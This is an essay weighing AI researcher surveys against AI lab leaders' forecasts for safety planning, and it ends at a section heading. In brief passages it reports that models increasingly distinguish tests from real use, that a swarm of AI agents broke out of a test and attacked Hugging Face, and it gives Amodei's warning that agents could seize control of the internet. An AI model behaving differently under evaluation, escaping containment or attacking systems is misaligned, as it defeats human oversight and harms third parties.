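# How much weight AI safety planning should give to expert consensus that current methods will stall

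## The disagreement and why safety planners must take a view

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Several companies are trying to build it. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among those that had made it a stated goal.

Researchers disagree about whether the methods these companies use can produce AGI. In March 2025 the field's main research society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, published a study of where AI research was heading, which included a survey of 475 people in its community, about two thirds of them academics (AAAI, 2025). According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely"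 that scaling up current approaches would yield AGI. Leaders of the largest laboratories were meanwhile talking about reaching AGI within a few years. By September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had gone further, telling reporters at the launch of the GPT-6 Astra model that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, considered the remark marketing.

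AI safety planners have to make decisions while this argument continues. Some of those decisions are expensive and some take years to have any effect, so it matters how much weight planners should give the 76%.

### What the two sides disagree about

Current methods use large neural networks trained on a great deal of data and computation. Reinforcement learning and extra thinking time were added later. A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, and the biggest networks have hundreds of billions of them or more. In the first stage of training, the network is given text with the next word hidden and guesses that word. A program measures how wrong the guess was and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After trillions of repetitions the network predicts text well, which requires a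 good deal of grammar, factual knowledge and reasoning that nobody programmed in. The AAAI panel described patterns of reasoning that "emerge automatically after large-scale training on petabyte corpora" (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). The panel also cautioned that such reasoning is plausible but not guaranteed to be correct.

A network that only predicts text makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further. In reinforcement learning, they let it attempt tasks, score the results and adjust its parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scores may come from human raters or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code runs. Developers can also give a model extra thinking time, which does not change its parameters. The model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer, using more computation on each question. The second *International AI Safety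 Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence written with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, credited this technique with particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science.

Scaling means improving a system by using more computation, data and parameters without changing its basic design. Stanford University convenes an expert panel on the state of AI every five years. In November 2026, the panel's 12 members credited scaling with the main advances of the previous five years. According to Constantin (2026), *Stanford AI100 report*, they also thought scaling was in trouble because new high-quality data is running short and computation for the most advanced models costs too much. The panel expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

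Giving models more time to reason is already one of the current methods, though, so someone can think scaling is nearly exhausted and still expect current methods to improve for years. Predicting a stall is a stronger claim, that current methods as a whole will enter a lasting slowdown and stop producing large gains before they reach AGI. Bengio and colleagues considered it plausible that by 2030 progress slows or levels off because of a lack of data or energy, but equally plausible that it keeps its recent pace, or accelerates dramatically because AI starts to speed up AI research. AGI could still come after a stall, since someone could find a better method the year after.

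This disagreement often gets confused with another, about whether AI will improve itself in a runaway loop once it is good enough at AI research. Many insiders expect that it will, and Naam (2026) makes the sceptical case in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*. A person can reject the runaway loop and still think that current methods will reach AGI through steady progress.

AGI is the loosest of these terms. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025), from the United Nations' telecommunications agency, defined it as matching or exceeding humans across "the full range" of cognitive tasks, while Schuett and colleagues had written "a wide range". A system could meet the "wide range" definition years before the "full range" one. Brockman conceded at the September briefing that AGI remains a "gray, fuzzy thing". AI's uneven abilities make the term even harder to apply. *The Crazy AI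 People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. In February of that year, Bengio and colleagues had reported that leading systems struggled to count the objects in an image. A system that can prove major theorems but miscounts the apples in a photograph is not AGI under the "full range" definition.

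The underlying disagreement is about paradigms, the shared sets of methods and assumptions within which a research field works. The AAAI chapter on robots and other embodied AI gives a short, admittedly simplified history of the field. In one paradigm, researchers represent knowledge explicitly, such as in logical rules. In another, neural networks learn from a blank slate. A third holds that intelligence comes from a body interacting with a real environment. Current methods belong to the blank-slate paradigm, which many researchers think is incomplete. About 62% of survey participants estimated that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning explicit and rule-based. If they are right, neural networks lack a component that more data will not supply.

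### What safety planning consists of

Safety planning means deciding in advance what to do about harm from advanced AI. Companies, governments and research funders all do some of it, and it falls into five kinds of work.

Research on keeping AI under control aims to get systems to do what people intend and to ensure that people can correct or stop them. The AAAI panel called today's techniques for this "extremely brittle". Testing looks for dangerous abilities before a model goes on sale. It has become harder because, as Bengio and colleagues found, models now more often distinguish tests from real use. Security includes protecting the models themselves, since a thief who copies the file of parameters has the model, and limiting which computers and accounts a model can reach.

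Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated documents in 2025 describing how they would manage the risks of more capable models. Most such efforts remain voluntary, and only a few jurisdictions have begun to write them into law. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes risk thresholds beyond which development must stop, and would let technical staff as well as leadership call an emergency pause. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Brockman and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, want laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI surpasses people, with safeguards in place before each step up.

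A fair amount of safety work would be worth doing even if AGI were a century away. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their own testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The case for those safeguards does not depend on whether current methods will stall.

The 76% should not reassure planners either, because plenty of researchers doubt current methods without doubting that AI is dangerous. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who contributed to the AAAI study, complained to *New Scientist* about vast investment in scaling without a comparable effort to understand the results, as TechSpot reported. He is also one of the best-known voices warning that people could lose control of advanced AI. According to The Decoder, 70% of the survey's respondents opposed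 halting research until safety mechanisms were ready, but 82% wanted any AGI that private companies develop to be under public control, which suggests that most of them take the subject seriously. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) covers a more recent survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems.

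### Why the decision cannot wait for the answer

A precaution's lead time is how long it takes to become effective after work on it begins. Lead times in this field run to years. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Even agreeing on the evidence takes time. Governments asked for the first *International AI Safety Report* at a summit in November 2023 and received it in January 2025.

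If a precaution takes five years to work and AGI is fifteen years away, a planner can think about it for ten years before starting. If AGI is three years away, the precaution will take effect two years after AGI arrives, even if the planner starts today.

The dispute will eventually be resolved, but a planner who waits until then is in practice planning as if the sceptics were right. If the insiders are right, the conclusive evidence will be AGI or something very close to it, and a precaution that takes five years to put in place will protect nobody for five years if work on it starts only then. If the sceptics are right, the evidence will be a plateau, which takes years to distinguish from a pause. Waiting may still be the correct choice, but planners should choose it deliberately.

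There is still a case for waiting. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts too early can entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data can leave society exposed. The history of control research supports the worry about acting early. Developers can now steer a leading AI system partly by choosing plain English statements of how a wise and peaceful person would respond. The AAAI panel wrote in 2025 that most AI researchers would have laughed at this idea five years earlier. Anyone who drew up a detailed plan for controlling AGI in 2020 was probably planning for the wrong kind of machine, and much of today's control research could have the same problem if the sceptical majority is right that AGI needs a new paradigm.

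However, the evidence goes out of date quickly. Williams cites measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, of the longest software tasks that leading systems complete half the time. Task length is measured in the hours a skilled person would need, and since 2024 it has doubled every three to four months. At that rate it grows six- to tenfold in ten months, which is less time than most legislatures need to pass a bill. The Stanford panel told readers that its report would be out of date by the time they read it.

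### Three broad answers

Some people think safety planning should follow the majority of experts. They argue that hundreds of researchers, most with no AI product to sell, know what the systems still lack (long-term planning, continuous learning, memory for particular events, and a grasp of cause and effect) and judge that current methods will not provide it. In their view, a government should not overrule these researchers on the word of executives who are raising money, and should put its effort into basic research and the harms that existing systems cause.

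Others would discount the majority and listen to insiders at AI companies, who see unreleased models and internal experiments months before any academic does. Insiders' forecasts have also been more accurate recently. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that company leaders were slightly too optimistic, while nearly everyone else expected slower progress than occurred. On this view, planners should prepare for AGI within a few years and treat the survey as a measure of how far academic opinion trails the technology.

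The remaining option is to choose precautions that make sense whichever side is right. Williams, who leans towards the sceptics, admits that they have no conclusive argument and so must give heavy weight in collective decisions to the possibility that they are wrong. Tests for dangerous abilities, incident reports and secure storage of models would be useful even if AI stopped improving tomorrow, so a planner can start with these without resolving the disagreement.

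This last answer, to choose measures that are sensible whoever is right, may be enough for cheap measures but not for expensive ones. A law that forces companies to halt large training runs would cost a great deal for little benefit if current methods were about to stall anyway, but it could be worth many times its cost if they were not. A planner weighing such a law therefore needs some idea of how probable each side's view is. The other two answers supply one, but each depends on an assumption. Deferring to the majority makes sense only if expert majorities tend to be right about this sort of question, and deferring to insiders makes sense only if their knowledge outweighs the bias from what they stand to gain.

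Planners can check both of those things. They begin by reading each group's exact words, because headlines tend to drop the qualifications. Then they look at how often research communities have judged a method's prospects correctly, and how the forecasts of the past few years have turned out. From this they can combine the two groups' views into a single probability that current methods will reach AGI by a given date, and compare it with what each precaution costs and how long it takes, to decide which ones to begin now. The probability will change as new systems appear, so they also need to write down beforehand which observations would make them tighten or relax the plan.

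## How to read the surveys of AI researchers

The 76% comes from one question in a long AAAI questionnaire for its community. Respondents judged how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI, and they answered in words such as "unlikely", without giving a date or percentage.

The phrase "current AI approaches" was ambiguous at the time. The panel worked on its study between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek released the first well-known models that use reinforcement learning to think at length before answering. A respondent who took "current approaches" to mean ever larger text predictors could answer "unlikely" and still expect the newer techniques to reach AGI. A respondent who counted the newer techniques as current was making a much stronger claim by giving the same answer. The 76% is therefore good evidence of what researchers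 thought about scaling, but weaker evidence of their views on current methods as a whole.

News reports narrowed the survey's question. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* replaced "current AI approaches" with large language models, the text-trained networks that power chatbots. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* did the same.

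### Who answered

Of the 475 respondents, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19%, or about 90 people, gave a corporate research environment. The corporate category includes every kind of company that does AI research, so staff of the few laboratories that build the most capable models can only have been a small part of the sample. About a fifth of all respondents were students. Just over half were in North America, and about a fifth each were in Asia and Europe.

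Live Science presented the 76% as a share of all 475 respondents, which is probably wrong. Respondents chose which themes to answer questions on, and most themes seem to have attracted a minority. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning, 36% those for *AI Perception vs. Reality*, the study's chapter on hype, and 31% those on robots and other embodied AI. If the share for the AGI questions was in that range, between about 150 and 260 people answered them.

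The 150 respondents were not a random sample of the field, because they chose to fill in the questionnaire and then chose the theme. If they had been a random sample, the true figure would very likely lie within seven percentage points of 76%, and a large majority would still be sceptical. Brooks's chapter and the embodied AI chapter both warn readers to keep this self-selection bias in mind. Around three quarters of the people who answered on each of those two themes said it was relevant to their own research.

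Self-selection could have pushed the AGI answers either way. People who find AGI plausible may be more willing to answer questions about it, but so may people who are tired of hearing about it. The survey included many of the latter, since 79% of respondents on the hype theme disagreed that the current perception of AI's capabilities matches reality. A planner can be fairly confident that most academic AI researchers doubted scaling in early 2025, but not that the share was 76% rather than, say, 65%.

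### What "unlikely" means as a number

A planner needs probabilities, and people attach very different probabilities to the same words. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had worked on the estimate, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. Their answers ran from 20% to 80%, although they had all agreed to the sentence.

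Some institutions have since assigned probabilities to such words, but their definitions differ. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change tells its authors to use "unlikely" for probabilities from 0 to 33% and "very unlikely" for 0 to 10%. American intelligence agencies use "unlikely" for 20 to 45% and "very unlikely" for 5 to 20%. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues asked volunteers what probabilities the words conveyed in sentences from the climate panel's reports. The volunteers' answers were closer to 50% than the panel intended, which suggests that the intelligence agencies' scale is closer to ordinary usage.

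The 76% lumps "unlikely" and "very unlikely" together, which adds uncertainty, but the two scales still give usable limits on the doubters' average probability that scaling yields AGI. If every doubter answered "very unlikely" and meant the middle of the climate panel's range, the average would be 5%. If every doubter answered "unlikely" and meant the middle of the intelligence range, it would be about 33%. An even split between the two answers gives 11% on the climate scale and 23% on the intelligence scale.

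The other 24% of respondents count too. They did not choose either of the doubtful answers, so suppose that they put the chance somewhere between 50% and 75% on average. A plain average over everybody (a crude way to merge opinions, but a transparent one) then has these limits:

- lowest: 0.76 × 5% + 0.24 × 50% ≈ 16%
- highest: 0.76 × 33% + 0.24 × 75% ≈ 43%

The 76% figure is the share of researchers who doubt that scaling will succeed, not the probability that it will fail. Because it doesn't measure how confident each researcher was, it is compatible with a community that gives scaling anywhere from a one-in-six chance to slightly more than two in five.

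The AAAI's question had no deadline, so these are also chances that scaling *ever* produces AGI, and the chance that it does so by 2035 is the same or lower. The chance that somebody ever produces AGI by any method is the same or higher, but the AAAI's question doesn't show how much higher.

### Why the researchers doubt scaling

The Decoder reported that the study's researchers regard the gaps in planning, continuous learning, memory and causal reasoning as fundamental shortcomings of current AI architectures. Some of these gaps are much stronger reasons to doubt scaling than others.

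The objection about continuous learning is the strongest because it follows from how developers build these systems and does not depend on a test score. Developers fix a model's parameters when training ends. The model can use what a user explains in conversation, but only while the explanation is in the text it is reading. A definition of AGI that covers "nearly all cognitive work" presumably includes getting better at a job, which even a brilliant new employee is expected to do. Developers can work around the problem by having the model keep notes or by retraining it every so often. The strength of the objection depends on whether good notes and frequent retraining amount to learning on the job, which is an open question.

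The AAAI's chapter on factuality describes language models as having "reconstructive memory", meaning that they rebuild a fact from information spread across the network instead of looking it up in a store. This helps explain why a model can fluently describe something that never happened. The usual remedy is to have the system search for relevant documents and answer from those. The panel accepted that this helps, but pointed out that a system searching the whole web may repeat satire as fact.

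The chapter on embodied AI argues that passive systems typically learn only correlations, whereas an agent acting in the world can test what causes what. A system that only reads text or watches video can learn that falling barometers go with storms, for example, but it needs to know more than that to predict what happens if someone pushes the needle down by hand. This is a good argument against pure text prediction but a weaker one against current methods, because reinforcement learning lets a model act and see the result. A model that changes a line of code and runs the program again is doing a small experiment. The chapter also grants that a body is not strictly necessary for learning about causes.

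Long plans are hard because errors accumulate. If a system gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake, it will complete a 100-step plan only 37% of the time (0.99^100). But if it gets each step right 99.9% of the time, it will complete the plan 90% of the time, so a small improvement in reliability can look like a sudden gain in planning. Of the objections to current methods, this one has held up the worst. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) cites METR's measurements, by which Anthropic's Mythos model could by May 2026 complete software tasks that take a skilled person about three hours, with 80% success. Software is an unusually favourable case, since a program can check much of the work, and a three-hour task is far shorter than a year-long project. Still, the weakness in planning that researchers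 called a fundamental gap in early 2025 has been shrinking since then.

Sceptics also point to diminishing returns. As developers add computation, a network's prediction error falls along a power law, meaning that each equal percentage cut in error requires multiplying the computation by the same factor. In measurements OpenAI researchers published in 2020, ten times the computation cut the error by about 11%. Cutting the remaining error by another 11% takes a hundred times the original computation, and the next 11% takes a thousand times. The AAAI panel also called the expense of paying large numbers of human raters a major bottleneck for scaling. Nobody disputes that following such a curve eventually becomes unaffordable. The argument is weak because nobody knows how prediction error translates into abilities, so developers could reach AGI before the money runs out, or AGI could require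 far more than they can afford. The curve also describes a fixed design, and better algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach a given error.

Some of the doubt arises because nothing guarantees that a language model's reasoning is correct. The respondents seem less bothered by this than the panel was. Only 37% of those who answered on reasoning thought a process needs guaranteed correctness to count as reasoning, which is sensible, since people rarely meet that standard.

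Together, these reasons make a respectable case that scaling alone was not enough in early 2025, but they do not prove that it could never be. The panel did not claim to have proved this, and it listed as an open question whether AGI-level reasoning needs breakthroughs beyond both language models and older rule-based techniques.

### Surveys that ask for dates

Other surveys ask when AI will reach some level of ability, whatever the method. The largest is the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. In October 2023, the group surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues.

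AI Impacts asked about human-level AI in two ways. Some participants gave dates for "high-level machine intelligence", when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others gave dates for "full automation of labor", when every occupation becomes fully automatable. The first group's combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047, while the second group's gave a 50% chance by 2116.

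The two questions should have produced similar answers. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, every occupation is automatable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, explains the later date by saying that full automation also requires economic deployment, but AI Impacts asked when machines could replace everyone, not when they would. Most of the 69-year gap seems to come from the wording. Perhaps "task" brings to mind something a computer might do next year, and "occupation" a surgeon. Participants in the earlier surveys had shown the same tendency, according to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a summary of the results.

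If rewording the question can change the answer by 69 years, the respondents did not have a settled date in mind. They made one up when asked, as most people would. Planners should therefore not base decisions on the difference between 2047 and 2055.

The dates also move quickly from one survey to the next. In 2022, AI Impacts asked 738 researchers nearly identical questions. Their 50% date for high-level machine intelligence was 13 years later than the one in the 2023 survey, and their 50% date for full automation was 2164, which was 48 years later. Only fourteen months separated the two surveys. OpenAI released ChatGPT in between, which presumably contributed to the change. AI Impacts also recruited from six venues in 2023 and only two in 2022, so part of the change may reflect who was asked.

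Over a longer period the dates have hardly moved. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported a survey from 2012 and 2013, when the best neural networks had only just become good at recognising objects in photographs. Their median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. Their definition was easier to meet than the later ones, since it required a machine to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Even so, it is odd that experts named the middle of the century both before and after machines could hold a conversation. One explanation is that definitions have become more demanding as AI has improved. Another is that people say "around 2050" when they believe something will happen but have no particular reason to expect it soon.

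A more recent survey has the most careful definition. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, runs a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, alongside superforecasters, people chosen for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026 it asked them about a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

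- In every occupation that is not mainly physical, the system outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The institute asked how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The median expert answered 80%. It then asked when this would happen, if it happened at all. The median expert answered 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also answered 80%, with a median year of 2047.

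The institute's own heading for this result has the median forecast as AGI "by 2050", which leaves out the condition. To get the plain probability of AGI by a given year, a planner has to multiply by the 80%:

| Year | Chance by then, if AGI comes before 2100 | Chance by then, overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The products are approximate because each figure is a median of separate answers. The overall chance passes 50% in the late 2050s, seven or eight years after the date in the heading.

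Even these figures are probably later than the dates that matter for safety. They are forecasts of when panel members will *agree* that AGI exists, which may be some time after it is built. The cost condition also excludes a system that can do everything but costs ten times as much as a person, and such a system could still be dangerous if someone could afford to run it.

A 20% chance by 2039 is far from reassuring. Participants in the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027. News reports give the median, but someone planning for a disaster needs to know about the early part of the distribution. Individuals also disagree widely, so a median of 2050 can hide a large group who expect AGI in the 2030s. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* puts the central estimates of prediction markets and of models that extrapolate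 from computing power in that same decade.

All these surveys age quickly. AI Impacts ran a successor to its 2023 survey in December 2024, but the results did not appear until September 2026, when the answers were 21 months old. The central date had earlier moved by 13 years in 14 months.

### Four claims that headlines merge

People who cite these surveys often run together four different claims:

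1. Scaling alone will not reach AGI.
2. Reaching AGI requires an idea that nobody has had yet.
3. That idea is decades away.
4. AI systems that fall short of AGI are not dangerous.

Someone who believes all four claims can relax, but none of the claims follows from the one before it, and the surveys provide good evidence only for the one about scaling.

Scaling could fail for lack of data, electricity or money, or because it needs a technique that researchers already have but nobody has yet combined with large networks. The AAAI's respondents seem to lean towards the second explanation. Most of them want to include symbolic techniques, which are as old as the field, so they are hardly calling for an unknown idea. Of those who answered on reasoning, 77% rated the integration of learning and reasoning approaches as very important. These researchers want to add something to neural networks,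 whereas Live Science's phrase "dead end" suggests that developers will have to start again.

The AAAI's question about scaling did not cover how far off a missing idea might be. Surveys about when human-level AI will arrive provide some indirect evidence, because they cover AI built by any method. If most researchers doubt scaling but the typical researcher still gives even odds of human-level AI by mid-century, researchers presumably expect to find the missing pieces within a few decades. This inference is loose, because the two surveys questioned different people. The chapter on embodied AI is more optimistic than the headlines suggest. It reports "no intrinsic obstacles" so far to embodied agents with human-level performance, and says researchers may already have some or even most of the building blocks.

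None of these surveys supports the claim that systems short of AGI are safe. The AAAI panel's chapter on ethics and safety states that AI can be unsafe today. In one of its examples, researchers reversed the sign of the objective in a system designed to avoid toxic molecules, and it generated highly toxic ones. That system was nowhere near AGI and could do only one thing. The panel also describes fraudsters who use AI to change their faces live on video calls with their victims.

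| Survey | Scaling alone will not reach AGI | A new idea is needed | The idea is decades away | Lesser systems are not dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI, 2025 | Tested directly: 76% doubt scaling | Partly: 62% want at least half symbolic techniques | Not tested by the scaling question | Not tested directly; the panel rejects it |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Not tested by the date questions | Not tested by the date questions | Indirectly: even odds by 2047 or 2116, by any method | Not tested directly; half see a 5% or higher chance of catastrophe from AI |
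| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Not tested by the date questions | Not tested by the date questions | Indirectly: about 40% by 2050, by any method | Not tested directly; most expect a very large impact by 2040 |

A planner should not treat the catastrophe figure as a measurement. AI Impacts asked for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, and half of the respondents gave 5% or more. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI who later sat on its 2025 panel, objected that framing questions this way promotes the idea of an existential threat. He was one of about 20,000 researchers AI Impacts contacted, of whom roughly one in seven took part. His objection is fair, especially since the same survey showed that changing a question's wording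 can move forecast dates a long way.

Researchers also express concern when asked milder questions. Tech Brew (2025) described a separate survey in which four in ten AI researchers said that AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% said it should. According to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, 77% of the AAAI's respondents put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI directly. In the November 2026 survey that Sandle covered, a majority favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced work. These results suggest that the profession does not consider AI harmless, but they are not estimates of danger, because researchers can want caution for many reasons.

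Tech Brew also reported that respondents who thought AGI inevitable were more likely to favour fast development and to see more benefits than risks. In that survey, sceptics about AGI were, on the whole, more worried about AI than those who thought AGI inevitable.

Experts on the 2026 panel expect AI to have large effects on society even if it falls short of AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute asked panel members to rate AI's effect on society by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. On average, experts gave a 70% chance to level 8 or above. Their answers on AGI imply only about a 20% chance that it arrives by 2039, so in most of the scenarios where they expect AI to matter at least as much as electricity, there is no AGI.

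## How to read the expectations of people inside the laboratories

The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives AGI roughly a 20% chance of arriving by 2039. Leaders of the best-known laboratories talk about dates ten years earlier, and OpenAI's president thinks AGI may already be here. Insiders, meaning the staff and leaders of the companies that build the most capable models, know things that outsiders don't, and many of them profit if people believe them.

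### What the leaders expect

Insiders' forecasts are hard to compare because they concern different things. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, separates several milestones that people often run together, including AI that can take over AI research, AI that can automate all white-collar work, and the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. These are the main forecasts that leaders made in 2026, converted to calendar dates:

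| Who and when | Capability | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic, June | "A country of geniuses in a datacenter" | Mid-2027 to mid-2028, if scaling laws hold |
| Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI, June | AI may do a considerable share of OpenAI's research | March 2028 |
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI, September | AGI, without a definition | Already here |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic, September | Misbehaving AI agents could take over the internet | March to September 2027 |
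| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind, October | The full range of human cognitive abilities | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes the most explicit argument that current methods are enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he wrote that over a decade of evidence supports scaling laws, the regular gains in ability that come with more computing power. If they hold for another year or two, he thinks the "country of geniuses" is likely. He defined that phrase in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) as AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, running as millions of copies. The sceptical majority disputes that condition, so they can accept his conditional forecast and still not expect AGI soon.

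Amodei's predicted dates have been fairly steady. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* reports that in January 2025 Amodei expected AI to outdo nearly everyone at nearly everything in two to three years. That meant January 2027 to January 2028, and by June 2026 the window had moved about five months later.

Amodei's September forecast, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), is about danger and doesn't require AGI. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm that behaved no better could seize control of computers across the whole internet. He was also worried because AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors.

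In June, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published a plan that contains the company's most specific forecast. According to 新智元's *奥特曼押注2028* (2026), OpenAI wants to build an automated AI researcher and believes that by March 2028 AI may be doing a considerable part of its research alongside its staff. This forecast falls well short of predicting AGI, since an AI could be excellent at AI research and poor at running a school.

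Brockman's remark is much less useful. After the release of GPT-6 Astra, he told an interviewer, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, announced that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test.

Altman's favourite word, "singularity", refers to a hypothetical point at which AI advances beyond human control and comprehension. Nobody has agreed on a measurable threshold for it, as Sanders (2026) notes in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*. In his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote that humanity was already "past the event horizon". By July 2026 he was saying that the singularity had arrived, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). In December he said that we are "on the eve"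 of it. Taken literally, the three statements run backwards, and without an agreed threshold to check them against, planners can ignore the word.

### Insiders who expect to need a breakthrough

Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, agrees with much of what the sceptics say. In January 2026 he told a podcast that AGI was one or two breakthroughs away, according to a summary in Stellar Moments' *Demis Hassabis* (2026). The podcast also covered continual learning, which is high on the sceptics' list. In October he still held that AGI, unlike present models, must think consistently and propose original ideas, as InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»: глава Google DeepMind змінив прогноз щодо появи загального ШІ* (2026) reports. He suggests testing for AGI by training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

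If the AAAI had asked Hassabis whether scaling up current approaches would yield AGI, he might well have answered "unlikely" along with the 76%, but he expects AGI by about 2029. He and the typical academic may both think something is missing and differ only on how long it will take to find.

Altman sounds more confident in current methods. He wrote in 2025 that the insights behind GPT-4 and o3, an early model trained to think at length, "will take us very far". That leaves open whether new insights will also be needed, and few insiders have said that they won't be.

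Hassabis's predicted dates for AGI are quickly getting earlier. 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) compares his statements. In April he thought AGI was very likely within five years, in June he said three to five, and in October two to three. Between June and October, the late end of his range moved about 20 months earlier, from mid-2031 to late 2029.

The newspaper gives progress at Isomorphic Labs, the drug-design company he also runs, as one of his reasons. Isomorphic says its system is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3, an earlier protein model, at predicting the hardest cases of molecules binding to proteins. That is impressive, but a specialised system's success is weak evidence about when a machine will have every human cognitive ability. Isomorphic had also raised $2.1 billion from investors in May.

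Google DeepMind has taken a similar position as a company. In September it announced that AGI was close as it opened an institute to study what comes afterwards (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*).

### What insiders know

Insiders use models that the public has not seen, and they have private information about how training runs are going and how much of their own research is done by AI.

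Unreleased models have produced important results in 2026. Within days of Brockman's and Huang's remarks, OpenAI disclosed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to AGI Society, the solution came from an internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and Astra formalised and verified the proof. Anyone judging OpenAI's progress by its best public model was underestimating it. In late November and early December, Anthropic and OpenAI told the American government that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in existing encryption, according to APPSO's *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜，下一代AI将发明过去无法发明的东西* (2026).

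Outsiders can now check some of this. A mathematician can verify a proof without trusting the company. The encryption weaknesses are harder to verify from outside, but people with access to the details have taken expensive steps. APPSO reports that the National Security Agency called for the move to new encryption to speed up immediately, and that eight technology companies brought their deadlines forward to the first half of 2027.

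Claims about research inside the laboratories have also become easier to check. Anthropic now gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and in November METR reported its findings from there. Many people then shortened their forecasts. Mowshowitz was exasperated with them because he thought the report confirmed what Anthropic and OpenAI had already been saying about their internal pace. He has a point, but it is reasonable to trust a claim more after someone without shares in the company has checked it. OpenAI also published its record of pretraining results in November, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

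Companies announce the experiments that work but still keep most failures private, so outsiders rarely learn how many large training runs disappointed. If insiders had good evidence of a coming stall, the public might not learn of it until much later. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) covers one exception, a training delay at Anthropic that Amodei disclosed in November.

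Insiders' private information also loses value with time. If a laboratory's internal models are six months ahead of its public ones, an outsider can catch up by waiting six months. That lead matters because, by METR's measurements, the software tasks that models can complete get three to four times longer in that time. But a six-month lead cannot by itself explain why one group expects AGI in 2028 and another in 2050. Most of that difference must come from how people extrapolate, and insiders have no private data about 2035. Planners should therefore give insiders a lot of extra weight on what AI will be able to do next year, but much less extra weight on whether the last obstacles to AGI will be overcome.

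### What could bias them

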